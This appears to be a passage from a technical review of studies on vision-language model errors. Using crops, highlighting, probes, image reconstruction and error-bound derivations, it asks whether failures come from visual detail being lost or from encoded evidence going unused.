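Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. About half stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL. These changes don't prove that information was lost, because a connector can rearrange vectors without losing any. On a test of retrieving similar bird pictures, the connector lowered top-five recall from 21.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% in Idefics2. It raised recall from 11.7% to 26.4% in Qwen2.5-VL, where the neighbours had changed most. A connector can't add information about the image, so Qwen2.5-VL's must have made existing information easier to use.

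Their second test addresses this question more directly. They trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output and treated badly reconstructed patches as places where detail was lost. On questions about photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA was less accurate when the patches showing the answer were harder to reconstruct. In one photograph, the fifth number was 8, but LLaVA answered "18", and patches covering the 8 were among the ten worst reconstructed in the image. Idefics2 was less accurate when patches anywhere in the image were hard to reconstruct, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

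I wouldn't read too much into the differences between models. <br>

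## Does more visual detail turn wrong answers into right ones?

If the visual tokens are too coarse, a closer view of the evidence should correct the answer. It did when BLIP-2 answered "ama" instead of "moma". Zhang and colleagues cropped the picture more and more tightly around the lettering, asking the same question each time, and the probability of "moma" gradually rose until the model got it right. In another picture, BLIP-2 first gave a bird's type as "white" and then, as the crop tightened, as "egret". The bird was white, so the model had apparently picked up its colour but not its species.

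They then ran a larger test on the TextVQA questions for which they had marked the evidence by hand. They cut out the smallest square containing the evidence, resized it to the model's input size, and gave it to the model together with the original image. The table shows accuracy without and with the crop, sorted by how much of the image the evidence filled:

| Model | Under 0.5% (773 questions) | 0.5% to 5% (2,411 questions) | 5% or more (1,186 questions) |
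|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 → 55.76 | 19.57 → 52.02 | 36.32 → 45.73 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.79 → 69.60 | 30.58 → 61.56 | 45.30 → 53.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 → 69.95 | 47.74 → 65.36 | 50.65 → 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 → 70.35 | 65.09 → 75.49 | 68.60 → 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 → 75.63 | 72.81 → 81.32 | 69.17 → 71.72 |

To find the net share of errors that the crop removed, divide the gain by the errors there were to begin with. For the smallest targets:

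LLaVA-1.5: (69.95 − 39.38) ÷ (100 − 39.38) ≈ 50%

GPT-4o: (75.63 − 65.76) ÷ (100 − 65.76) ≈ 29%

For the largest targets, the same calculation gives 13% and 8%. The crop therefore helps most when the target is small, as the resolution account predicts.

These shares are net figures because a crop can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If cropping had lost LLaVA-1.5 three points this way, it would have had to correct 55% of the errors to reach the same total. TextVQA gives partial credit when only a few of its ten human annotators gave the model's answer, so the percentages are shares of lost points, not exact counts of questions.

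### What the remaining errors mean

Even with the crop, LLaVA-1.5 still lost 30 points on the smallest targets and GPT-4o lost 24. Both models had an enlarged view of the evidence, so it's tempting to blame the remaining errors on readout. But enlarging a crop can't add detail that the photograph lacks. The average TextVQA image is 954 × 818 pixels, so evidence that fills 0.5% of it covers:

954 × 818 × 0.005 ≈ 3,900 pixels, or a square about 62 pixels wide

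LLaVA-1.5 receives that square stretched to 336 pixels a side, and some of the text in it would be hard for anyone to read. Other errors may occur because the encoder discards the relevant difference, the question needs outside knowledge, or the annotators worded a good answer differently.

Errors unrelated to target size are easier to find among the largest targets. LLaVA-1.5 scored only about 50% on these without the crop, and the crop added just six points, bringing it to 57%. With the crop, it scored higher on the smallest targets (70%). Questions about large targets must be harder in some other way, perhaps because a larger box tends to hold more text.

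In the same work, LLaVA-1.5's score on the full TextVQA benchmark rose from 47.8% to 59.8% when a separate text-recognition program supplied the words in the picture as text, which bypassed the image almost entirely. Such programs also miss words, especially small ones, but the model still lost about 40% of the points with a transcript, so illegible letters are probably not its only problem.

### What a crop changes besides detail

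A crop is a poor test of resolution because it makes several changes at once. It puts more tokens on the evidence, may restore pixels that the model lost when it shrank the original, and removes the evidence's surroundings. It also indicates where to look, since a person who knew the answer chose the region. It makes the input longer too, but this seems to matter little, because Ge and colleagues corrected almost no errors by enlarging a random region.

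Marking the place could matter a lot in TextVQA, because the marked box contains the text of the answer. A model that copied the text in the crop would often be right without working out which words in the picture the question was about.

*LookWise* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding a crop turned a right answer into a wrong one. Asked what is prohibited when driving on a street, the model correctly answered "speeding" from the full image. With a crop of a "SLOW DOWN" sign added, it answered "slow down". The crop was accurate, but it gave the sign's text more influence over the answer. In TextVQA, the same influence would usually favour the right answer.

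Zhang and colleagues conclude that the small size of the target causes the errors. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that giving a small target its own image corrects many errors. It can't show how much of the correction comes from the finer view.

### Highlighting the evidence without enlarging it

The highlighting method in *Seeing but Not Believing*, by Liu and colleagues, leaves the evidence at its original size. It takes an attention map from the layers that locate evidence best, smooths it, and darkens the parts of the image that received little attention:

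new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5 · e) × old pixel

Here e is the smoothed attention score, which is close to 1 in the most attended areas. Pixels keep their full brightness at a score of 1 and lose half of it at a score of 0. The number of pixels and tokens covering the evidence doesn't change.

Across eight models and four datasets, highlighting raised the average share of exactly matching answers from 64.4% to 70.1%, a gain of 5.67 points and a net reduction in errors of about 16%. On the readout account, the tokens already contained the detail, and highlighting only helped the model use it.

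However, four of the eight models didn't use their own attention maps. Extracting maps from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues darkened the images for those models using maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gain was similar with the borrowed maps (5.8 points on average) and the models' own (5.5 points), so the borrowing doesn't seem to inflate the result. But for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, the gain can't show that their own attention was on the evidence, because the maps came from another model.

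Darkening the background may also change the encoding, since a sign's vector partly reflects its surroundings. Accuracy clearly depended on how the altered image looked. It fell by 5.1 points without the smoothing step, and it also fell when the background was darkened too strongly. The highlighted image may therefore have given the language model better tokens, which would fit the resolution account just as well.

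The highlighted images also came with a different prompt, which told the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. A separate test used a prompt to focus on the relevant evidence, without darkening any of the image, and scores rose by only 0.1 points on average. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but that test left out the instruction to use only words from the picture, and that instruction alone could produce more exact matches.

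The individual dataset scores for LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL without highlighting are all multiples of 1/128, as they would be if each dataset had supplied 128 questions. The scores with highlighting are not, so the two sets of scores may come from different numbers of questions. If so, part of the gain could be due to chance. With 128 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 points.

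### Removing the surroundings

*HiDe* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that zooming works mainly because it removes the background. On V*, the small-object benchmark, enlarging whole images did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it on questions about several objects. Masking more and more of the surroundings, with the image size fixed, steadily raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy. Adding empty padding lowered accuracy, so even blank areas did some harm.

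The first of these tests doesn't isolate the effect of enlarging the object, though, because doubling the width and height of the whole image quadruples the number of tokens for both the object and the background. If background tokens interfere with the answer, the extra ones could cancel out the benefit of seeing the object in more detail.

The images in this experiment also hadn't lost much detail. V* photographs average 2,246 × 1,582 pixels, or about 4,500 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, and Liu, Hu and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens. Ge and colleagues found that the benefit of zooming depends on how much the model has shrunk the image. Near the original resolution, isolating the region was enough to correct most of the errors that zooming corrected. With about 17 times fewer pixels, isolating the region corrected only 29% to 41% of those errors on V*, and enlargement mattered more.

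In their final method, Liu, Hu and colleagues cut out the relevant regions, packed them into a compact image that kept their relative positions, and added it to the original. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* from 79.1% to 92.1%. When they padded the compact image back to the original size, accuracy was 88.0%. They attribute the difference to the blank tokens. But some of that 4.1-point difference may come from enlargement, because they required at least 256 tokens per image, so the model would have enlarged any compact image smaller than about 448 pixels square.

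### An experiment that would separate the factors

A cleaner experiment would vary enlargement, surroundings and marking independently, which gives eight versions of each question. The difficulty is changing one factor without changing another. Blanking out everything except the evidence, for example, also marks the evidence. The table gives one way around this:

| Factor | How to change it | Control |
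|---|---|---|
| Enlargement | Encode the evidence on a finer grid, from the same pixels | Enlarge a random region instead |
| Surroundings | Blank out everything except the evidence and several decoy regions | Blank out the evidence and keep the decoys |
| Marking | Add "look at the top left" to the question | Name a wrong place |

Marking the place in words can show that the visual tokens already held enough detail to answer correctly. In most models, the question comes after the image and can't alter those tokens, so if naming the right place corrects an error and naming a wrong place doesn't, the detail must already have been there. Drawing a circle or darkening the background can't show this, because both change what the encoder receives.

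The experiment needs to test every combination of changes because the effect of one can depend on another. Suppose enlargement alone corrects 20 of 100 errors, removing the surroundings alone corrects another 20, and the two together correct 70. At least 30 errors then need both changes, and crediting those corrections to either one would be arbitrary. A further comparison should use the original pixels for the enlarged region, to separate the effect of finer tokens from that of new detail.

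Ge and colleagues came closest to this design when they tested errors that a sharp crop corrects. Masking the surroundings corrected 23% to 38% of these errors, depending on the model, versus 9% to 15% when they left a random region visible. Enlarging the region from the same blurry pixels corrected far more, as the previous section described. In one photograph, the unenlarged crop was clear enough for a person to see that a bag was purple, but Qwen2.5-VL named the colour only after they enlarged those pixels. In another, the model called a spider on a sail a bird in every version made from the shrunken image, and only the original pixels corrected it.

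They also gave the models the whole image plus a second copy of the tokens from the right region, which marks the region without changing the original visual tokens. This corrected only 4% to 9% of the errors, compared with 1% to 4% for a copy of random tokens. If emphasis were enough, the copy should have helped more. But nobody trained the models to treat repeated tokens as a hint, so pointing out the region in words might work better.

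This evidence favours the resolution account for the errors in the sample. However, the sample includes only errors that a sharp crop corrects, and readout failures may well be concentrated among the errors that persist through every crop.

### Where accuracy levels off

The simplest test changes only the size of the whole image. Ge and colleagues ran it on V*, TextVQA and ZoomBench, a set of multiple-choice and counting questions about small regions. They counted an answer only if it was right and the model also gave it better than even odds. The last column adds an enlarged crop of the evidence to the full-size image:

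| Model and benchmark | About 1/17 of the pixels | About 1/4 of the pixels | All pixels | All pixels plus crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, V* | 47.6% | 69.6% | 79.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, V* | 55.0% | 69.1% | 84.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TextVQA | 43.9% | 68.5% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, TextVQA | 44.1% | 66.5% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ZoomBench | 22.2% | 29.3% | 38.0% | 47.6% |
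| Qwen3-VL-8B, ZoomBench | 33.5% | 37.8% | 42.8% | 53.8% |

More pixels turn many wrong answers into right ones. On V*, increasing the pixel count from a seventeenth of the original to the full amount removed 60% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors. Accuracy for both Qwen models levelled off on V* and ZoomBench near the original image size, where there were hardly any pixels left to add. On TextVQA, accuracy was still rising between a quarter of the pixels and all of them.

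Accuracy can level off as resolution increases even though the model hasn't extracted all the detail. When the Qwen models already had the full-size image, the crop gave them no new detail but removed 70% of their remaining errors on V*. InternVL3-8B levelled off even earlier, scoring 69.6% on V* with both a quarter and about a third of the pixels. Adding a crop to the larger of those images raised its score to 93.2%.

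Enlarging a crop also helps only up to a point. For objects, enlarging the pixels the model had already seen kept helping until the region was 6 to 12 times its initial size per side, which takes 36 to 144 times as many tokens. For text, the benefit levelled off by 4 times, and very large versions did worse. Doubling the width and height of object crops beyond their true resolution in the original photograph corrected another 8 to 27 percentage points of the errors, depending on the model and benchmark, although this added no new detail.

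So for many small objects, the limiting step is how the encoder turns pixels into tokens. This is still a resolution problem, although finer tokens may only have strengthened evidence that was too weak to decide the answer.

The text results suggest a different mix of errors. At full size, the crop removed about 9% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors on TextVQA and produced no net reduction in Qwen3-VL's. About a quarter of the answers were still marked wrong with the crop. Some of those photographs probably lack the needed detail, and some answers probably differ only in wording, but some of the errors could be readout failures. On ZoomBench, roughly half of the answers were wrong even with the crop.

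Using a larger language model can also raise accuracy when the image stays the same. In tests by Liu, Hu and colleagues, the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.3%, 79.1% and 87.9% on V* with the same token limit. The 32B version made 42% fewer errors than the 7B version. This suggests that some of the 7B version's errors came from poor use of the tokens, although the versions' encoders may also differ, because training can change the encoder.

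Evidence from the leading commercial models is more limited. In Vohra and Xu's test, the smallest text Claude could read grew roughly in step with how much the model shrank the image, so resolution still matters for Claude. On the V* benchmark, Liu, Hu and colleagues list scores of 66.0% for GPT-4o and 95.7% for OpenAI's o3, which can crop and enlarge images while it reasons. But o3 is also a much stronger reasoner, so the 30-point difference can't all be attributed to zooming.

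### When a closer view doesn't help

Sometimes a crop doesn't help because the model can already answer the question without it. Shen and colleagues describe a question about the brown powder on a drink, which the model correctly identified as cocoa with or without a crop. They found many questions in POPE and the general-purpose benchmark AOKVQA for which cropping left the model's confidence unchanged or lowered it. The model was usually confident in these answers before cropping.

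An unchanged average can also hide changes in both directions. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on TextVQA at full size was 75.3% without the crop and 75.2% with it. But in Ge and colleagues' results, the crop spoiled 39 of the 1,000 answers, so it must have corrected 38 others. If one counted only corrections, those 38 would look like support for the resolution account.

Cropping most clearly hurts accuracy on questions about relations between objects. Zhang and colleagues note that their automatic method, which crops a single region, is especially limited on questions about relations and counting. When Liu, Hu and colleagues applied this method to the V* questions about the relative position of two objects, accuracy fell in four of five models, including a drop from 76.3% to 71.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

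Cropping both objects didn't solve the problem. With the cropped regions placed one after another, the same model scored 94.8% on questions about a single object's attributes but only 73.7% on questions about position. The position score rose to 88.2% when the regions kept their relative positions. The first arrangement showed each object clearly but lost the layout needed to answer position questions. A crop's failure to correct this kind of error is therefore weak evidence about whether the original tokens held the answer.

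## Can the right answer be decoded from the visual tokens?

Cropping and enlarging an image change what the model receives, so they give only indirect evidence about the original tokens. A probe tests those tokens directly. If it can predict the right answer from the model's internal states for new images where the model answers wrong, the tokens probably contained the detail.

### How a linear probe works

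Most probes are linear. For a yes-or-no property, the probe turns a vector of internal states into one number:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

The h's are the numbers in the vector, and a positive score means "yes". Training adjusts only the w's and b, and the vision-language model stays frozen. If there are more than two options, the probe computes a score for each and picks the highest. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can't do much processing of its own. A large network could learn to recognize dogs from raw pixels, so its success would be weak evidence about the model being probed.

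An image produces hundreds of visual tokens, but a linear probe takes a single vector, so most studies average the tokens first. This averaging causes several of the problems described below.

To find where visual information is lost, researchers train a separate probe at each stage. Suppose probes for the direction a dog faces score 95% on the encoder's output, 94% after the connector and 60% in the last layer of the language model. The connector kept the direction, and the language model either lost it or changed it into a form that a linear probe can't decode. Scores can also rise between stages. Later stages normally receive no new information from the image, so a rise means that they made existing information easier to decode.

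### Probes that outperform the model

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, asked models about very simple drawings, such as whether two circles overlap and whether two lines cross zero, one or two times. They then probed two small open models, using 11,100 new images of circles and 6,300 of lines:

| Model and task | Probe before the connector | Probe after the connector | Model's own answers | Guessing |
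|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, lines | 99.5% | 99.6% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| Phi-3.5, circles | 99.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% | 50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, lines | 100% | 100% | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, circles | 100% | 100% | 83.6% | 50% |

Missing detail can't explain most of these errors, since a linear classifier on the averaged visual tokens gives the right answer almost every time. However, the images contain only two large shapes, and both models are small and old.

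Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, extended the comparison to photographs and to the language model's output. The table shows their results for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5. The last two tasks use computer-generated scenes:

| Task | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connector | Probe on the language model's output | Model's own answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
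| Everyday objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% | 6.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 6.6% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 6.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 25% |
| Relative position | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 25% |

For dog breeds, accuracy drops about three points at the connector and more than sixty in the language model. The probe on the language model's output does almost as badly as the model's own answers, so the errors don't seem to come merely from how the model words its answers. A larger language model helps somewhat. In the related LLaVA-NeXT, going from 7B to 34B raised breed accuracy from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder probe stayed at about 90%.

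*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in other tasks that depend mainly on vision. The models did worse than their own vision encoders, even though the visual information remained accessible in the connector and the language model, according to the summary of that paper in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026).

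### When the probe fails too

The visual tokens must contain information about relative position, even though the probe on the encoder identifies it only half of the time (last row of the table). LLaVA-1.5 itself answered 63% of these questions correctly and its 13B version answered 74%, while a language model without the image scored 25.6%, about what guessing gives. The probe's low accuracy therefore doesn't support the resolution account, although Chandhok and colleagues conclude from it that the encoder loses this information.

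Averaging the tokens is a likely reason, because it discards where each patch was. A picture of a cat to the left of a dog contains much the same patches as a picture of a dog to the left of a cat, so after averaging, the two can give the probe nearly the same input.

A probe can also fail because of how researchers define the right answer. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, tested models on yes-or-no questions about documents, charts and simple images. They kept only examples that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had got wrong. At every layer of three larger models, they trained separate probes on the averaged visual tokens, the averaged question tokens and the last position. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the best probe on the last position easily beat the model on three of the four tasks:

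| Task | Best probe | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8% | 68.0% |
| Checking the spelling of a word | 79.8% | 54.4% |
| Naming a part of a page | 92.9% | 66.5% |
| Comparing values in a chart | 70.5% | 63.3% |

The probes on the averaged visual tokens mostly scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that averaging may have diluted the detail, and point out that the image came before the question. That order alone could explain the result. If the background is white, the right answer is "no" to "Is the background black?" and "yes" to "Is the background white?", so visual tokens computed before the question can represent the background perfectly and still not predict the answer. To test whether they represent it, a probe would have to predict the colour.

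Theodoridis and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same question about every image in a set. They used a driving simulator to make images that differ in a single respect, such as whether a pedestrian is there, how many traffic barrels there are, which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which way a bicycle is heading. They also trained some probes on separate averages for the left and right parts of the image, which preserves a little of the layout. They tested five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. Their scores correct for guessing:

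corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

So 90% accuracy on a question with two possible answers becomes a corrected score of 80%.

With the truck 5 metres away, probes on the encoder's output, averaged over the whole image, could barely decode which blinker was on. When the left and right of the image were averaged separately, the corrected score was about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL. In the middle layers of the language models, the whole-image probes' score rose from about 10% to 90%, though the probes there also took input from the last position, which comes after the question. So the encoder had preserved the layout, and the language model had used it to compute which blinker was on.

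The results for the bicycle's direction were different. At 5 and 10 metres, Ovis2.5's encoder preserved the direction in its spatial layout, but probes that average over the whole image decoded it poorly throughout the language model. The language model did not turn this information into an answer. In InternVL3.5, much of the information was already lost at the connector. A pedestrian's direction was hard to decode anywhere, even at 5 metres.

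Every property became harder to decode with distance. Probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres but less well at 30 to 50, and the bicycle's direction was close to undetectable from 20 metres on. This is what the resolution account predicts. At 30 metres, the box around a pedestrian is 49 × 92 pixels in an image of 1,920 × 1,080:

49 × 92 ÷ (1,920 × 1,080) ≈ 0.2% of the image

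But averaging the tokens also works less well for small objects. The tokens on that pedestrian make up roughly 0.2% of the average, so the probe could miss a pedestrian that its tokens represent clearly. In Ovis2.5, the corrected score for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model, so the visual tokens contained more information about the pedestrian than the earlier probes detected. Probing only the tokens at the pedestrian's location would be a fairer test.

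### What the language model adds to the visual tokens

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu and colleagues tested whether six visual tasks can be done using only the visual tokens' value vectors. The tasks included outlining objects, finding the object that a phrase describes, and matching points between two images.

Most of these tests don't use a trained probe. One finds the object that a phrase describes by running the phrase through the language model and picking the image patches whose value vectors have the largest dot product with the phrase's vector. Another matches points between two images by looking for the most similar value vector in the other image.

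In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the best value vectors beat the connector's output on all six tasks. The score for finding described objects rose from 59.6 to 64.8, and the score for matching points rose from 36.9 to 46.1. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of all the heads and layers. On the outlining tasks, performance rose until about layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. Liu and colleagues think it fell because later layers turn to producing text.

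Some visual information also seems to have been lost before it reached the language model. The original encoder, from before LLaVA-OneVision's training, beat the connector's output on all six tasks and the best value vectors on three. So the language model refined the visual information but didn't always make up for the earlier loss.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested how much the language model can make up for by damaging the visual tokens on purpose. They used 567 images of animals and people with 2,840 marked parts, such as ears and tails. Instead of training a probe, they applied the logit lens to the patches covering each part and checked how highly the part's name ranked:

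score = 1 − log(rank) ÷ log(number of words in the vocabulary)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a rank of 8 gives a score of 80%, which is about the average that the LLaVA models reached.

They then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model lowered scores slightly, so the encoder had normally already added most of the needed context to those patches. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model lowered scores a lot. But when they blocked it only in the encoder, scores largely recovered over the layers of the language model. The language model could apparently use the rest of the cat to identify an isolated patch of fur as a tail.

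A probe that fails on an object's tokens at the encoder doesn't prove that the model can't identify the object, because other tokens may hold the missing information. But they can't supply every detail, such as the first two letters of "moma" in a street scene. The score also doesn't require "tail" to rank above "ear", so part of the recovery may come from recognizing the cat and ranking all of its parts highly.

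### Redrawing the image from the visual tokens

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used an image generator instead of a probe. They passed the visual tokens' states from the last layer of a frozen vision-language model through a small network to the generator, to reconstruct the original picture. They trained the network and the generator only on real photographs.

Li and colleagues tested three models on images of animals with an altered number of legs, from the same collection in which models look at the right part of the picture but miscount. The models answered almost none of the questions correctly. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures. The altered number still showed in 97.8% of the pictures from Gemma-4-E2B, 93.4% from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% from Qwen3.5-4B.

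Because the generator was trained only on photographs of ordinary animals, it should tend to draw the usual number of legs when its input is vague. It drew the wrong number for the species, so the tokens must have specified that number. The overall shapes also matched the altered image better than its ordinary counterpart. For Gemma, the overlap in shape was 0.94 with the altered image and 0.83 with the ordinary one, where 1 is a perfect match.

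The vision-language model never uses the last-layer states of its visual tokens, because attention in each layer reads the states from the layer below. But the model computes those last-layer states from earlier ones, so any detail in them must also have been in the states that attention did read.

This is strong evidence against the resolution account for these errors. It doesn't show that the models had counted the legs, because the people looking at the pictures did the counting. The tokens could encode the outline of every leg without encoding the number of legs, and the model would still have to work out the number from the outlines.

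The result also can't be extended to small details. Li and colleagues chose coarse properties that an encoder should capture, and the legs of an animal that fills much of the picture are large. The redrawn images reproduced fine texture poorly. That a generator can redraw a fifth leg doesn't show that the tokens could separate "moma" from "ama" on a distant sign.

### What a successful probe proves

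One objection to all these comparisons is that researchers train the probe on the task but don't train the model on it. In the dog breed test, the probe learns to recognize each breed's vectors from labelled examples, while the model has to rely on its earlier training. Even for circles, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that the choice of training examples matters. A probe trained on circles that barely overlap or barely miss each other was also perfect on easier pictures, but a probe trained on the easier pictures did badly on close calls. A model that learned about overlap from everyday images may do badly on close calls for the same reason.

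The redrawing test and most of the tests on value vectors avoid this objection because they involve no training on the questions. Another way to answer it is to train the language model as well, as Kawasaki and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, keeping the encoder and connector frozen. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 92.3% on colours and shapes and from 66.5% to 83.4% on parts of a page. The language model received the same visual tokens as before, so they had probably held much of the information that it failed to use before training. But accuracy reached only about 68% on spelling and 67% on charts. The visual tokens may lack some of the detail needed for these tasks, or the language model may need more training.

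A probe also has the advantage of choosing from a short list. Chandhok, Theodoridis, Kawasaki and their colleagues reduced this advantage by giving the model the same options in the question. But a choice between two options needs little detail, however fair the comparison is. A yes or no is worth one bit of information. Reading one of the random five-character codes that Vohra and Xu put on their labels takes far more:

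log₂(22⁵) ≈ 22 bits

Even if a probe can usually detect whether a word matches a given spelling, the visual tokens may not contain enough information to read the word without that spelling.

The probe may also rely on a cue that correlates with the right answer. In the spelling task, the wrong spellings are misreadings by a small model, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". A probe on the last position could learn that non-words are usually wrong, without using the image. Training a probe on the question alone would show how much of the accuracy could come from such cues.

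Chandhok and colleagues ran a control with randomly shuffled labels. If a probe does well on these, it can memorize arbitrary labels, and its success on the real ones means little. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and any misleading cue, so the control can't reveal one.

Matched images are a better safeguard. In the driving scenes, the street looks the same with and without the pedestrian, so a probe can't infer the answer from the street. Theodoridis and colleagues also tested their probes on a simulated town not used in training, and then on real photographs. The probes for pedestrians at about 5 metres were right on 82% to 98% of the photographs, depending on the model. The probes for the number of pedestrians were right on 62% to 90%, though this test used only 52 photographs. The researchers had no real photographs for the blinkers, and they didn't test direction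 on real photographs.

The hardest objection to answer is that the model may not use the information that the probe finds. In its last step, the model chooses "left" over "right" when a fixed weighted sum of the last state is positive, but a probe can use different weights. Suppose the state has two numbers. The first is always 0.5, and the second is +1 when the left blinker is on and −1 when the right one is. A probe that uses the second number is always right. If the model's output layer uses only the first, with a positive weight, the model outputs "left" every time.

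Something like this seems to happen in InternVL3.5. With the truck at 5 metres, a probe on the last state identified which blinker was on almost perfectly, but the model's answers were close to chance.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested whether the models respond to what the probes found by adding the probes' weights to the models' internal states, or subtracting them, and asking for a description of the image. After they pushed the visual tokens in Ovis2.5 towards "no pedestrian", the model described the same country road without the person it had mentioned before. Similar changes turned one traffic barrel into two and a left blinker into a right one in the descriptions. For these properties, the probes had therefore found directions that can change the model's description, although this doesn't prove that the model relies on them when it answers normally. The method didn't work for the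 direction of pedestrians and bicycles, which the probes had decoded poorly.

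## What share of errors comes from missing evidence and what share from unused evidence?

The probe results so far compare a probe's overall accuracy with the model's. To count the causes of errors, researchers have to apply the probe to each wrong answer. Veikherman and colleagues did this in *Encoded but Unused* and estimated that the model had encoded the evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Their lower bounds, which allow for mistakes by the probe, are 77.5% and 61.0%.

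They estimate P(φ = 1 | error), the share of errors that are readout failures, using a probe's yes-or-no result, M, in place of φ.

### The questions and the probe

The study's 6,074 photographs come from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset that gives the location and attributes of each object. They contain more than 17 objects each on average. Each question asked for the colour, material or shape of a named object and listed every allowed answer (11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes). To avoid ambiguous questions, the study excluded objects with two values for the same attribute and images with, say, two cars of different colours.

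The probe has one part for the attribute and one for the object. The attribute part applies the logit lens to each visual token inside the object's box, which ranks every word in the vocabulary, and computes:

score = competing words ranked below the right word ÷ all competing words

If a traffic light is red and "red" outranks eight of the other ten colours, the score is 0.8. A small classifier takes the average score over the box at each layer, about thirty numbers in all. It learns from values that the dataset marks as present or absent for each object.

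The object part compares the object's name with the rest of the vocabulary and learns to tell the inside of the box from the outside. An error counts as unused evidence only if both parts give a positive result.

This design partly answers the objection that a probe may find information in a form the model can't use. The probe relies on directions that the model's output layer associates with words, whereas an ordinary linear probe can pick any direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. It also did better than the ordinary probe on nearly every attribute, although the two performed about equally on the material attribute in Qwen.

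The best combination paired the attribute part with a different object probe, based on attention from the question's words. Its AUROC was 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The attention probe alone distinguished the box from its surroundings with AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.96. So these models usually attend to the named object, as the earlier attention studies found.

Shape was the hardest attribute to detect. Veikherman and colleagues suggest that a small patch of a table can show that it is red or wooden, but only the table's outline shows whether it is round.

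### Deriving the bounds

Write μ for the true share of errors with unused evidence, and m for the share in which the probe detects no evidence. Among errors, m has two sources:

m = μ · P(M = 0 | φ = 1) + (1 − μ) · P(M = 0 | φ = 0)

The first term can't be negative, so m is at least as large as the second. But P(M = 0 | φ = 0), the rate at which the probe correctly reports missing evidence, is unknown. As a substitute, Veikherman and colleagues add noise to the object in every image that the model got wrong and measure n, the share in which the probe now detects nothing. If the unknown rate is at least n, then m ≥ (1 − μ) · n, and therefore:

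μ ≥ 1 − m/n

The upper bound works the same way. They blur everything except the object, which should make the evidence easier to detect. They then assume that when evidence is present, the probe detects it at least as often as it does in these edited images. This gives μ ≤ (1 − m)/e, where e is the share of errors in which the probe detects evidence after the blurring.

For LLaVA, m is 100% − 84.4% = 15.6%. The value of n follows by arithmetic from the published lower bound:

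n = 0.156 ÷ (1 − 0.775) ≈ 0.693

Out of 1,000 errors, the probe detects no evidence in 156. If it identifies only 69.3% of the cases in which evidence is missing, there could be 156 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 225 such cases. That leaves at least 775 errors with unused evidence. The same calculation for Qwen gives n ≈ 0.77.

The upper bound, about 95%, is less useful. It is 84.4% divided by 88.8%, the share of LLaVA's errors in which the probe detected evidence after the blurring. The bound is approximate because the 88.8% comes from a series of measurements in which the figure for the unedited images was 86.5%, not 84.4%.

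The lower bound also depends on how much noise the researchers add. At their strongest setting, 90% noise, the probe detected evidence in 10.4% of LLaVA's errors, which would raise the lower bound to about 83%. They used 30% noise because the right answer is still visible at that level. With less noise the bound falls, and with none it is zero.

### When the bounds fail

Both bounds rest on what Veikherman and colleagues call the probe-dominance assumption. For the lower bound, the assumption is that when evidence is really missing from an original image, the probe detects nothing at least as often as it does in the noisy images. They reason that the probe targets exactly this kind of evidence, while noise removes it only imperfectly. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because that would require knowing φ.

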